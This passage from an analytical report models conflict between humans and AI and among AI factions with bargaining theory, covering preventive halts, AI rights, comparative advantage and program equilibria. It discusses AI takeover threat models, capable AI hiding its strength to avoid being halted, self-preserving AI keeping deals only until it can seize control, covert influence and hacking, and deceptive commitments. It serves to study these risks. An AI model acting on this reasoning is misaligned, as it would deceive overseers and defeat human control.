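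Humans differ from most declining powers in that they are building their own rival, so they could stop building it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models a situation in which humans can halt the move to more capable and independent AI after a first period of cooperation. They do so if they expect the later agreement to give them less than the present one. Halting can lose gains that both sides could have shared, unless the AI can commit in advance to how later gains will be divided. Preventive action might therefore mean cancelling a training run, and it would lead to war only if the machines, or the people who profited from them, could resist the halt.

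### Keeping a war limited

Goldstein's remaining cause concerns escalation. He distinguishes total war, in which each side tries to disable the other completely, from limited war, in which each fights for a better position in later peace talks. He models the choice as a stag hunt, a game in which both sides do best by cooperating, but a side that cooperates alone does worse than if it had not cooperated. The numbers are one side's payoffs, and the other side's are the mirror image.

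| | The other side fights a total war | The other side shows restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Fight a total war | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Show restraint | 0 | 0.4 |

If the other side shows restraint with probability r, showing restraint is worth 0.4r and total war is worth 0.1 + 0.2r. Each side therefore has reason to show restraint only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies have often limited their fighting without a written agreement. The economist Thomas Schelling attributed this to focal points, conspicuous stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. A coastline can be one, as can the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. Such limits work best when they apply to both sides, for example when each spares the other's cities to protect its own.

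Goldstein thinks humans and machines would lack many of these symmetries. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory of their own. Their data centres might be in human cities, where humans couldn't attack them without killing their own people. Tit for tat, the strategy of treating an opponent as it has treated you, requires an equivalent response, and it isn't clear what that would be if a machine attacked a hospital.

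This is a weaker explanation of why war would start than the argument from power shifts. Fearon thought that two sides in a stag hunt could easily solve their problem by talking, and Powell regards such games as at best a weak explanation of war. Saklakov also describes a version of the confrontation between humans and AGI as an assurance game, another name for a stag hunt, with one peaceful and one violent equilibrium. Machines that can negotiate in ordinary language could propose limits explicitly instead of relying on a landmark such as a coastline. Goldstein could answer that the two sides would have to negotiate during a war, after they had already failed to agree.

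The prospect of total war might help to keep the peace. If the payoffs in the table are shares of the disputed resources, a limited war destroys a fifth of them and a total war destroys four fifths (d = 0.8). Both sides would lose so much in a total war that neither optimism nor a power shift could rule out a deal. A lack of focal points is most dangerous when the two sides expect a limited war and then can't keep it limited.

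### What might make a settlement easier

Goldstein proposes better tests of military capability, research into how AI systems reach decisions, and war games. He also suggests designing AI systems to analyse evidence as humans do, so that both sides' forecasts are more likely to agree.

Testing would work less well if strong machines had a reason to fail the tests. Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew was highly capable. Mohseni shows that if such systems aren't too common, and they expect to gain more from continuing than they lose by hiding their strength, all of them hide it. This includes well-aligned systems that value being allowed to continue, so discovering a deception wouldn't show that the AI was hostile. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

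Better information can also lead to war. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and became readier to fight as it grew more confident that it could not accept his aims. Research into AI systems' goals might similarly convince humans that they would rather fight those systems than satisfy them. Powell adds that a state may choose war because deterring an attack forever would be a greater burden than trying to remove the threat. Humans could reach that conclusion if they had to guard against every powerful AI system indefinitely.

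To address power shifts, Goldstein recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AI systems from improving other AI systems. Slowing the growth and stopping it have different effects, as an extension of the earlier example shows. In every column of the table, the machines start with a 0.3 chance of winning, and a war destroys a fifth of the resources. The table gives the humans' total payoff from fighting immediately and the most they could get from peace, again calculated by the present author.

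| Rounds | Fight at once | Peace: chance jumps to 0.9 in round 2 | Peace: chance rises by 0.2 a round to 0.9 | Peace: chance rises to 0.5 and stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.68 | 1.56 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 4.48 | 2.96 | 4.40 | 5.20 |
| 20 | 11.20 | 6.32 | 7.76 | 12.40 |

Slower growth gives the humans more good rounds before the machines become dominant, so attacking first benefits the humans only if they expect at least eight rounds instead of three. But if they care about a long future, even a slow rise to dominance gives them a reason to attack. A cap at 0.5 removes that reason however many rounds there are. Both sides would have to expect the cap to last, since the humans would fear its removal as much as they had feared the growth.

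The machines might also limit themselves. Fearon notes that a rising power can gain by giving up some sources of its new strength, if this saves it from attack. A promise of good behaviour wouldn't be enough, because a machine that intended to break it could make the same promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) studies a similar problem between states competing for powerful AI. One state is about to gain a decisive advantage, and only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate the other's sovereignty. The other has to decide whether to start a preventive conflict. On Fearon's account of signalling, the rising state would have to do something that a less restrained state would be unwilling to do. For a machine, that might mean giving humans lasting control over part of the computing power it runs on.

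Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike to replace the missing focal points. Humans could give AI systems a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that a conflict would have a border. They could also separate military AI systems from civilian ones, or give some AI systems bodies. He also borrows the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of publishing a "price list" for acts of war. His version might pair each human city with a computing cluster that humans would destroy if the machines destroyed the city.

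These proposals might conflict with Goldstein's advice on power shifts. A territory with its own data centres would give the machines something to lose, but also a base. He also suggests building AI systems with varied designs and tying them to particular nations, which would make it harder for them to combine against humans. If that worked, they might also find it harder to agree on a settlement and enforce it among themselves. His other proposals include legal rights, trade and a place for AI systems in democratic institutions.

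Some of the causes he mentions more briefly would remain despite all of this, because they don't depend on two rational sides failing to agree. A government might blame AI systems for unemployment and attack them to distract voters from the problem. Machines that act within fractions of a second might force human commanders to decide too quickly and so make more mistakes.

### When the machines are far stronger

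The formula for the bargaining range also shows why Goldstein limits his argument to AGI with roughly human power. The machines will never concede more than 1 − p(1 − d), which is roughly their chance of losing plus the share of resources they would lose by fighting. If they have a 99% chance of winning and would lose 1% of the resources, the humans can get at most about 2%. The suffering a war would cause humans doesn't raise this limit. People facing destruction would accept almost any terms, but that gives the machines no reason to offer better ones.

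A peaceful settlement with a superintelligence might be hard to tell apart from surrender. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed, and for humans this could be less than they had before AI. A small share needn't mean poverty, because AI could make the resources humans keep much more productive. But bargaining alone doesn't ensure that the share will be large enough to avoid poverty.

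The settlement would also be fragile. When d is 0.01, the limit d/(1 − d) is about 0.01 too, so even a slight disagreement about the odds could rule out any deal both sides would accept.

The model suggests that any war between machines and their makers would come before superintelligence, while the humans can still expect to win but can see that they soon won't. Goldstein describes human-level power as a wide band in the middle of the range of AI capabilities, but gives little reason to think that machines would stay there for long.

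Any binding agreement would therefore have to come early. Mohseni argues that it has the best chance while humans still have leverage, because later terms would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power. By then, the AI might also be able to outwit whoever was supposed to enforce the agreement. Without one, what humans kept would depend on whether the machines still needed them, cared about them, or faced another power that could force the machines to share.

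## Whether trade, law or dependence would keep the peace

A machine power that could easily win a war would have little reason to offer humans good terms, but it might still gain more by leaving them alive and productive than by robbing or killing them. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues this about an ASI that gives human welfare no weight. In his example, the ASI's goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. He first assumes that humans can defend their property, then removes their defences one at a time.

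### From punishment to payment in advance

At first, humans can still punish theft. If the ASI steals the zinc instead of buying it, humans decide whether to respond, for example by fining it, reducing its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The ASI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, and worst if it steals and is punished, so it buys the zinc if it expects punishment. It will expect punishment only if punishing it would harm humans less than the theft does. Thompson compares the thefts that aren't worth punishing to the crime that every society tolerates. An ASI could therefore take a great deal through many thefts that are each too small to be worth punishing, though Thompson doesn't discuss this tactic.

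He then assumes that the ASI is too strong for any government to punish but has equally strong neighbours. If it takes everything, people move part of their production to a rival's territory and never come back. An ASI that cares enough about its future takings will therefore take only a share, leaving people enough that they don't move. This protection fails if the machines collude, and the next section considers whether they would stay rivals. It also covers only what people can take with them, such as skills and equipment, and not fixed resources such as a zinc mine.

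In the third model, people have nowhere to go and a single dominant ASI can take whatever it likes, but people who have lost everything will produce less the following year. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has an "encompassing interest" in its output, and so taxes its subjects but leaves them enough to keep working.

Let S be what the ASI gets by taking everything now, s what it can get in each later year after doing so, and T a yearly tax that people can bear. With a yearly discount factor of δ, taxing for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Taxing is at least as good if

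δ ≥ (S − T) / (S − s).

Suppose, using numbers made up for this report, that the ASI can either take 100 once and nothing afterwards, or collect 40 a year in taxes for ever. Restraint is the better choice if δ is above 0.6. The taxes are worth 400 when δ is 0.9, but only 80 when it is 0.5.

Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, because a machine with backups has no natural lifespan. Some researchers propose giving AI systems short-term goals so that they won't seek power or resist shutdown, but Thompson warns that this could make a powerful one more predatory. In Saklakov's model of shutdown, however, a patient agent has more reason to seize control in the first place. A patient machine might therefore overthrow its makers and then tax them moderately.

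Humans who survived under such a ruler would still have lost an existential conflict. Thompson accepts that his reasoning also applies to slavery, since an owner who wants many years of output would provide slaves with food, healthcare and education if doing so raised that output enough.

In the last model, the ASI has only one opportunity to take from humans, perhaps because many machines have insecure claims to the same people. It would steal any surplus that people produced for sale, so they produce only what they need themselves, which is too little to be worth stealing. The ASI can then look for zinc elsewhere or pay now for zinc that people will make later. Suppose the trade would be worth 50 to it on delivery and its best alternative is worth 30 now. It pays in advance if the delay reduces the trade's value to it by no more than 40%.

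Thompson adapted this model from Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. His ASI can steal from people, trade with them or ignore them, but it can't threaten them. A bandit who finds an empty storehouse can order the villagers to fill it, and a superintelligence could presumably do the same. In the model, people keep their promise because the ASI would otherwise seize what little they had, but the model doesn't count the work they would save by breaking that promise.

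Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans can't impose credible sanctions, they have no way out, and the ASI is short-sighted.

### When the land is worth more without people

His list omits an assumption of the monopolist model, which is that the yearly tax is larger than what the ASI could get each year after taking everything. Thompson assumes this because people who have been robbed produce less. But an ASI with its own robots could find another use for the land and energy that had supported those people. The table, again the present author's illustration, keeps the single taking of 100 and the tax of 40 a year and changes only what the land and energy would yield without people.

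| Yearly yield without people | Discount factor needed for restraint | Value of taxing at δ = 0.9 | Value of taking everything at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 400 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 400 | 280 |
| 35 | 0.92 | 400 | 415 |
| 60 | None below 1 | 400 | 640 |

If the machines could get 60 a year without people, the formula requires a discount factor of at least 1.5, which is impossible for an agent that prefers earlier gains. Patience then makes taking everything more attractive, because a patient machine gives more weight to later years, when it would get more without people. At δ = 0.99, taking everything is worth 6,040 and taxing is worth only 4,000.

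Thompson briefly considers an ASI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, such as by polluting. He suggests that people might bribe it to stop, and that the worse the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But however hard they tried, it is difficult to see what they could offer a machine that has no use for their resources.

An ASI that could use the resources of other planets might give up very little by sparing people, but Thompson's ASI would treat even a small loss as a reason not to spare them.

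### Contracts instead of a truce

Thompson's machines are already too strong to defeat. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers an earlier stage, when AI systems are moderately powerful and a war would be risky for both sides. Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. If a system's goals overlap with a company's by 40%, the company has good reason to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and courts and police would support the company. The misaligned system has a matching reason to resist. Threatening to punish it would not add any deterrent, because it already expects humans to switch it off.

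They model the result as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither attacked than if both did. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the side choosing the row.

| | The other side attacks | The other side does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Do not attack | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

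The numbers are schematic and are based on the assumption that attacking is easier than defending. Attacks by humans include shutting a system down or retraining it, which software companies regard as ordinary maintenance. The company gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system will retaliate.

A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because an attack might leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would keep the peace alone. The right would benefit AI systems only at humans' expense, and humans couldn't credibly promise to keep honouring it as the systems improved.

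They propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI system could then design a vaccine in return for computing power to use for its own goals. Courts could enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides would gain from it. In the model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3 and leaves them free to trade again, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. An AI system with property would also have something to lose, so the law could deter it with fines.

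Violence is still a possible outcome, however, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, which gets it 1,000 instead of nothing. The rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and how much trust peace requires depends on the value of the trade. By the present author's arithmetic, if all future trade is worth 5,001 to each side, each must be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack. If it is worth 6,000, each needs to be only 50% sure, and at 10,000 about 17%.

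With heavy enough discounting, even an endless series of exchanges is worth less than an attack, though Salib and Goldstein, who leave discounting out, remark that including it would generally just mean more exchanges. If each exchange is worth 3 and the discount factor from one exchange to the next is δ, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. For two sides that trade daily, that is equivalent to a yearly discount factor of about 0.8, which doesn't seem demanding. If they trade only once a year, almost any impatience or doubt about the future would make an attack more profitable.

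Past trade doesn't prevent an attack either. A machine that had completed a million exchanges but expected only a thousand more would earn 3,000 by continuing and 5,000 by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed end.

They support their case with evidence from human conflicts. One survey they cite found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace. The trial is the most convincing evidence, because in the other cases peaceful relations may have encouraged the trade. But all three concern humans, whose needs and abilities are much alike, and none involved a trading partner that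 was learning to do everything the other side could do.

The rights might also help AI systems gather the wealth and influence they would need for an attack. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it looks, because the same rights give the systems a reason for restraint. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* takes up their proposal but admits that granting AIs legal rights in response to signs of misalignment seems risky and would probably be very unpopular.

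### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Salib and Goldstein concede that the rights they propose provide safety only as long as humans have something to sell, and that otherwise the machines' best move is again to seize what humans own. People could sell land and materials, but only once. After that, their safety would depend on the value of their labour.

Human labour may keep some value for longer than expected, for example in delicate manual work, but Salib and Goldstein think that AI systems will probably come to do every valuable task more efficiently than people. They argue that AI systems could still benefit from hiring people because of comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are can make sense if your time is worth more elsewhere. In their example, Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half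 an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees. Betty needs an hour and charges $300, so Alice hires her. Similarly, an AI system whose only goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could spend its time on mathematics. Thompson uses this principle to explain why an ASI would want human workers to tax.

A human worker can't add hours to the day, whereas an AI system can copy itself and work in parallel. Salib and Goldstein therefore say that humans are not guaranteed a comparative advantage. But chips, energy and materials would still be limited. The economist Noah Smith has argued that if machines had extremely valuable uses for these resources, hiring people for less valuable work could remain worthwhile.

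The wage might still be too low to live on. Suppose a robot can do a day's server maintenance for $5, including whatever its chips and energy could have earned elsewhere. No employer who cared only about cost would pay a person more than $5 for the same work. If a day's food, housing and energy cost $20, people could have a comparative advantage in server maintenance and still starve. The wage would rise if chips had more valuable uses, but machines would also bid for land and energy, which would raise the cost of living. A later section looks at horses, whose labour lost its value to machines.

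Comparative advantage doesn't imply that the machines would let people live. The principle compares trading with not trading and assumes that each side keeps its property either way, so it leaves out the option of taking that property. If people's work is worth less than the resources that keep them alive, a machine that doesn't care about them loses nothing by taking those resources.

### Whose property would machines respect?

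In the podcast interview AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi makes an argument that doesn't require people to remain useful. He proposes giving AI systems property rights so that they come to depend on the existing property system. He argues that they then wouldn't rob or kill humans, because doing so would undermine a system extremely valuable to them. His essay *The case for AI property rights* adds that an AI system that allowed others to expropriate humans would have reason to fear being next. He thinks the protection of property comes more from the logic of coordination than from innate human values, so the same logic would apply to machines.

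*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that machines could keep property law for themselves and exclude humans. It points out that human societies protect animals only as far as human values and tastes require. People did not respect the property rights of dodos, and did not always respect those of other human cultures. The online essay *On owning galaxies* objects more broadly that property rights depend on someone's power to enforce them, and that a much stronger AI would overturn the present system of power.

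Assadi's argument seems most plausible if machines differ widely in ability and expect newer ones to overtake them, because a rule that the obsolete lose their property would then threaten nearly all of them. But a rule that only biological owners lose theirs would threaten no machines and be just as easy to understand and enforce.

### Deals that last until a takeover

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the AI researchers Bengio, Cohen and colleagues expect any deal with a self-preserving AI to be temporary. They accept that both sides could gain from a deal while the AI is useful but too weak to disempower people. But under a deal, humans could still switch the AI off later, and a takeover could remove that danger. An AI that wanted the best possible chance of survival would therefore keep the deal only until it could take over. In the meantime, it would have a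 reason to end its dependence on human workers.

Bengio and colleagues think AI may be more like an invasive species than a predator, because developers are designing AI systems to do what people do. A predator needs its prey, so hunting it to extinction would harm the predator too. A native species that faces a superior competitor for its niche often declines and sometimes disappears. They also argue that two states with nuclear weapons can keep the peace because each could destroy the other, but that such a balance may not be possible with a sufficiently intelligent AI.

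Dependence could keep the peace for a while, but only if each side depended on the other. Suppose, in Salib and Goldstein's original game, that each side needs the other to keep the power stations running. A successful surprise attack might then be worth 2,500 instead of 5,000. Peace is worth 3,000 to each side, so each would do better to keep it as long as it expected the other to do the same. If better robots later made the machines self-sufficient and raised the value of their attack above 3,000, the machines would do better to attack, whatever the humans did. Humans who foresaw this would attack too. Peace also fails if only the machines are dependent, because the humans then gain by striking first. These payoffs are the present author's illustration.

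A machine that still needed people could also gain power over them without a war. Bengio and colleagues suggest that it might pay individuals and companies to work for it, covertly influence political leaders, or hack critical infrastructure. If it knew a newer version was about to replace it, it could have reason to act at once despite poor odds of winning.

Their prediction is most convincing for an AI that puts survival above everything else. An AI with other goals would have to weigh the extra security against the lost trade and the chance that the takeover would fail. Thompson's monopolist shows that an AI might even take over and keep people at work. But it would then set the terms, and humans could not hold it to the old ones. Only other machines could enforce those terms from outside, and they would need to be strong enough to punish it and have something to gain from doing so.

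## Whether machine factions would fight each other

Other machines could restrain a powerful ASI only if it hadn't already disabled them. If several survived with comparable power, they would have to settle their disputes much as humans and machines would, though they would have some methods that humans lack. For example, an AI system might let a rival read its code, or rewrite its own goals to include keeping a promise.

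### One power or several

Whether the first very capable AI system would stay the only one depends largely on timing. Suppose it needs a time A to prepare an attack that would disable a rival for good. The rival starts later, by a lag L, and then needs a time D to prepare a defence that would hold. The leader can win if

A < L + D.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attack takes 10 days and the defence 5. If the lag is 60 days, the leader wins long before the rival is ready. If the lag is 3 days, the rival's defence is in place on day 8, two days before the attack.

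The offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to attack compared with defending, affects both A and D. In computer security, it may shift as both sides spend more. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker finds one at random, and the defender has repaired one. The attack has only a 1% chance of failing, because both sides must have found the same flaw. If the defender has repaired 95 flaws, 95% of such attacks fail. AI that makes flaws easier to find might therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

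A leading system might not attack its rivals even if it could win, especially if it had many of them. If it has a 90% chance of disabling any one rival, and the attempts are independent, it has a 59% chance of disabling all of them if there are five, but only a 12% chance if there are twenty. It also can't be sure it is the leader. A system that suspected a secret laboratory was ahead of it would have more reason to spend its time on defence.

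A lead could also grow until nobody could challenge it, if AI systems improve themselves fast enough. If capability doubles every four months, a faction with a six-month lead is about 2.8 times as capable as each rival. Rivals that improve at the same rate never catch up, but three of them together would be slightly stronger than the leader, assuming their capabilities simply add up. If capability doubles every week, the same lead makes the leader about 67 million times as capable as each rival, and no coalition could match it. Training a new model currently takes months, which makes the slower case more likely, though a system that could keep learning without a new training run might improve much faster.

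A close race, slow self-improvement and strong defences all make a multipolar world more likely. Nobody knows the times involved well enough to forecast whether one will emerge.

### Where the factions would divide

The most obvious way for machine factions to divide is by state, because states already compete. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. States seeking influence abroad would then commission the most powerful systems. Those that gave power less priority would lose influence to those that gave it more. Rendall et al. think this could threaten catastrophe even if the systems were aligned.

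Their evidence is about the United States and China rather than machine factions, and they see reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both countries have nuclear weapons. Machines that fought along these lines would, at least at first, be weapons in a human conflict.

A split between AI systems from different developers looks milder, since the companies share courts and customers. But *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (Torges, 2021) argues that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each one were successfully aligned.

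Factions might also form by lineage, with all the copies of one model on the same side. Copies that all wanted more paperclips to exist would have no reason to fight each other, but copies that each wanted to keep themselves running could compete for the same chips. Copies of one model could also end up on opposing sides if two armies gave them opposite orders.

Factions might instead form around shared goals, regardless of who owns the systems. Misaligned systems in rival states could have more in common with each other than with the governments that paid for them, and humans would find this kind of faction the hardest to anticipate.

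### Conflict that costs the machines, and conflict that doesn't

Fearon's puzzle about why rational rivals fight also applies to machine factions. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (Clifton, 2022) tries to list every way in which agents that maximise expected utility could end up fighting. It calls a conflict costly if there is some other outcome that all of the agents would prefer.

Private information and an inability to make binding promises can each cause costly conflict between machine factions, as they can between machines and humans. Clifton adds miscoordination, in which the agents could keep to a peaceful arrangement but fail to settle on the same one. For example, each may commit to accepting only certain terms before it knows what the other will accept. He argues that these three causes cover all but a few implausible cases, such as an agent refusing to cooperate because it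 fears that somebody will punish cooperators.

At least one of the agents might also lose nothing, by its own values, from a conflict. A purely spiteful agent wants whatever its opponent doesn't want. An unforgiving one would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything less than its preferred terms. Clifton thinks both extremes are unlikely, but milder versions would still make a settlement harder to reach.

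The bargaining model can be used to estimate how much harder it is to reach a settlement when each side dislikes the other's gains (the calculation is the present author's). In the earlier example of evenly matched sides, each expected 0.4 from a war and the bargaining range was 0.2 wide. Now suppose that each side loses half a point of satisfaction for every point the other gets. A war is then worth 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to each, and a share of x is worth x − 0.5(1 − x). Neither side accepts a share below about 0.47, so the range shrinks to about 0.07. If each side minds the other's gains as much as it values its own, both would accept only an equal split, which is worth no more to either than war.

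Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the agents that do best relative to others, an agent gains by giving up one point to make a rival lose three. Clifton suggests finding and removing training environments that reward this. An AI might also learn human biases towards conflict from data about human behaviour, including biases that those humans wouldn't endorse.

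### Agents that can read each other

Much of the case for peace rests on AI systems being software. In Salib and Goldstein's original game, the players have no way to make binding promises. If two machine factions played it, both would attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if neither attacked.

Now suppose that each faction hands the decision to a program that can read the other's program before acting. Each could use, for example, the program "refrain if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise attack". If both do, both get 3,000. A faction that switches to any other program gets attacked and can get at most 1,000, so neither has a reason to switch, which makes the pair of programs a program equilibrium. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) builds on a formal version of these games by Moshe Tennenholtz (2004).

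A program that cooperates only with identical programs is fragile, because a difference as trivial as a misplaced comma would start a war. A more flexible program, known as FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. DefectBot, which never cooperates, can't exploit it. Clifton cites a general result by Kalai and colleagues (2010) that agents can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure alone, if they can make their commitments depend on each other's and can also draw lots together.

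The result shows only that peace is possible, because two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium. "Any efficient outcome" includes a 70–30 split in favour of either side, so the factions would still have to agree on which side gets the larger share.

Factions that can read each other could also overcome the problem of private information. Sometimes it is enough that they can prove their strength. The strongest faction does so to get better terms, the next strongest follows so that it isn't taken for a weak one, and eventually silence looks like weakness. This fails if the proof would give away something useful, as it would for a machine that had found a weakness in a power grid. Clifton suggests that two AIs could each copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the two sides needed to strike a bargain. A faction might also reveal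 its secrets only after its rival had committed not to exploit them. The factions could then replace the war with a lottery that gave each side the same chance of winning as the war would have.

The most thorough solution is to change what the factions want. In a "value handshake", two AIs build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes how a single AI might do something similar to itself. If the AI promises to reward others for treating it well, they won't believe it, because it will have no reason to keep the promise once they have done so. If it visibly rewrites its goals so that it would hate to break its word, the promise becomes credible, and the AI does better even by its old goals. This works only if the AI needs others to treat it well and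 they can see at least part of its new goals.

Miller and colleagues suggest that fierce competition would push all the surviving AIs towards almost the same goals. These AIs could still fight, because their goals would be suited to surviving among rivals, and agents that each want to survive can fight over the means to do so. In the story that opens their paper, coalitions of superintelligences go to war over the resources of the universe, and members spend much of their new wealth persuading their partners that they won't betray them.

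### Is the program on show the one that is running?

A faction could show its rival a peaceful program and run a different one. The two might solve this by building a successor together, with both watching what goes into it, but either could still have a second system hidden elsewhere.

Even a genuine copy could be hard to interpret. A modern AI system's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, so it is harder to work out from a copy what the system would do in a crisis than it is with the one-line program above. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* lists interpretability tools, which help people or machines understand how such systems work internally, among the capabilities that AIs might develop to make their commitments verifiable. In the story by Miller and colleagues, an AI that has sincerely rewritten its goals still searches itself for a hidden mechanism that its former self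 might have planted to restore the old ones. If the AI can't be certain that its new goals will last, a rival has even less reason to be. The ability to rewrite goals also makes an AI's reputation a weaker guarantee, because its goals might change between making a promise and having to keep it.

Superintelligent factions might eventually overcome most of these obstacles, but Clifton is more worried about the period before they can. AIs may learn to start a destructive conflict well before they learn to design trustworthy successors, and at that stage they might be little better than humans at making credible promises. An AI that knew how to make itself more transparent might fall behind while it did the work. He also mentions a more permanent obstacle, which is that the only way to find out how willing a very complex civilisation is to fight might be to run simulations that need a lot of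 computing power.

Partial progress could make things worse. An AI that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, and Clifton notes that AIs might then commit to carrying out threats more often, with greater losses overall.

### Racing to commit first

Two perfectly honest AIs could still fight if they had already committed to incompatible demands. Suppose they have 100 units of computing power to divide, and each locks in a demand for 70 or 30 before it can see the other's. If the demands differ, each gets what it asked for. If both ask for 30, they split the remaining 40 equally and get 50 each. If both ask for 70, they fight and end up with 10 each.

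| | The other demands 70 | The other demands 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Demand 30 | 30 | 50 |

If the other AI demands 70 with probability q, demanding 70 yields 70 − 60q on average and demanding 30 yields 50 − 20q. These are equal when q is 0.5. In the mixed equilibrium, where each AI chooses at random and neither can do better by changing its odds, each therefore demands 70 half the time. A quarter of encounters end in conflict, and each AI averages 40, although each would get 50 every time if both always demanded 30.

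The game has two other equilibria, in which one AI always demands 70 and the other always gives way. An AI that visibly commits to 70 first leaves its rival a choice between getting 30 by giving way and 10 by fighting. Both AIs therefore race to commit first, and if neither learns of the other's commitment in time, they fight.

The AIs need not be in equilibrium, and *A high-level model of AI bargaining* deliberately doesn't assume they are. In the example, an AI demands 70 whenever it thinks the chance of the other AI demanding 70 is below 50%. If both put that chance at 40%, both demand 70 and conflict is certain. Each AI chose sensibly given its beliefs, but both underestimated the chance that the other would demand 70.

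If an AI promised to back down whenever it found that the demands clashed, a rival that knew this could safely demand 70. An AI might even refuse to look at its rival's commitments, to show that the rival has nothing to gain by committing early. If both refuse to look, neither can adjust to the other.

A reader who commented on the post suggested making the punishment proportional. Suppose each side commits to getting 51 out of 100, and destroys whatever the other takes above 49, plus half a unit for every unit by which its own final share falls short of 51. Both end up with 47, which is far better than a war. But by this report's calculation, the same rule would leave both with nothing if each demanded 70, so it helps mainly when the demands nearly fit. Clifton proposes a more general solution, a series of fallback commitments in which each clash leads to another round of bargaining.

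### Fighting more cheaply without demanding more

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, April 2026) sets out plans to develop another remedy. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. The agents don't have to agree on a fair split. They make the demands they would have made anyway, but agree in advance to make any resulting conflict less destructive.

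The Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group behind the agenda, gives the example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50% and the other 80%. If the talks fail, both will try to take over, and one will set off a doomsday device. Under a "renegotiation program", both would stick to their demands and still attempt a takeover, but without the device, which both prefer.

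An AI could limit the damage from threats by adopting a "surrogate goal", an additional aim whose failure would do little harm. Clifton's example is preventing a rival from simulating clouds. The AI treats a threat to simulate clouds just as seriously as a threat against something it really cares about, so a rival that wants concessions can threaten to simulate clouds instead and expect the same response. If the AI refuses and the rival carries out its threat, the damage is trivial.

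All of this depends on the AIs' demands not changing. Suppose the AIs in the example above agree that a clash will leave each of them with 20 or 30 instead of 10. The table, calculated for this report, compares AIs that keep demanding 70 half the time with AIs that adjust their demands to the milder outcome.

| What each gets after a clash | Average payoff if demands don't change | How often each demands 70 if demands adjust | Average payoff if demands adjust |
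|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 50% | 40 |
| 20 | 42.5 | 67% | 36.7 |
| 30 | 45 | 100% | 30 |

If conflict becomes less destructive and the AIs respond by taking more risks, both end up worse off than before. The agenda compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to be less careful. It expects an AI to take part only if its rival's participation doesn't encourage higher demands, but how to check this is still an open question. The AIs might also disagree about which improvement to adopt. In 2024, DiGiovanni and colleagues identified conditions under which each agent would choose the same one, and under which no agent would end up worse off than if it had fully conceded. In the example, that means getting at least the 30 in the last row. But the agenda lists several of those conditions among the assumptions still to be relaxed or better understood.

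The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that advanced AIs would probably adopt such methods without any help, but worries that someone might rule them out by mistake. For instance, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval as a precaution. If a war between AIs then killed the humans, no one could give that approval, and the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test current models for reasoning that would close off these options, study what else might do so, explain the problem to AI companies, and prepare for AI systems to take over some of the research. It reports informally that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

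### Superintelligence that learned alone

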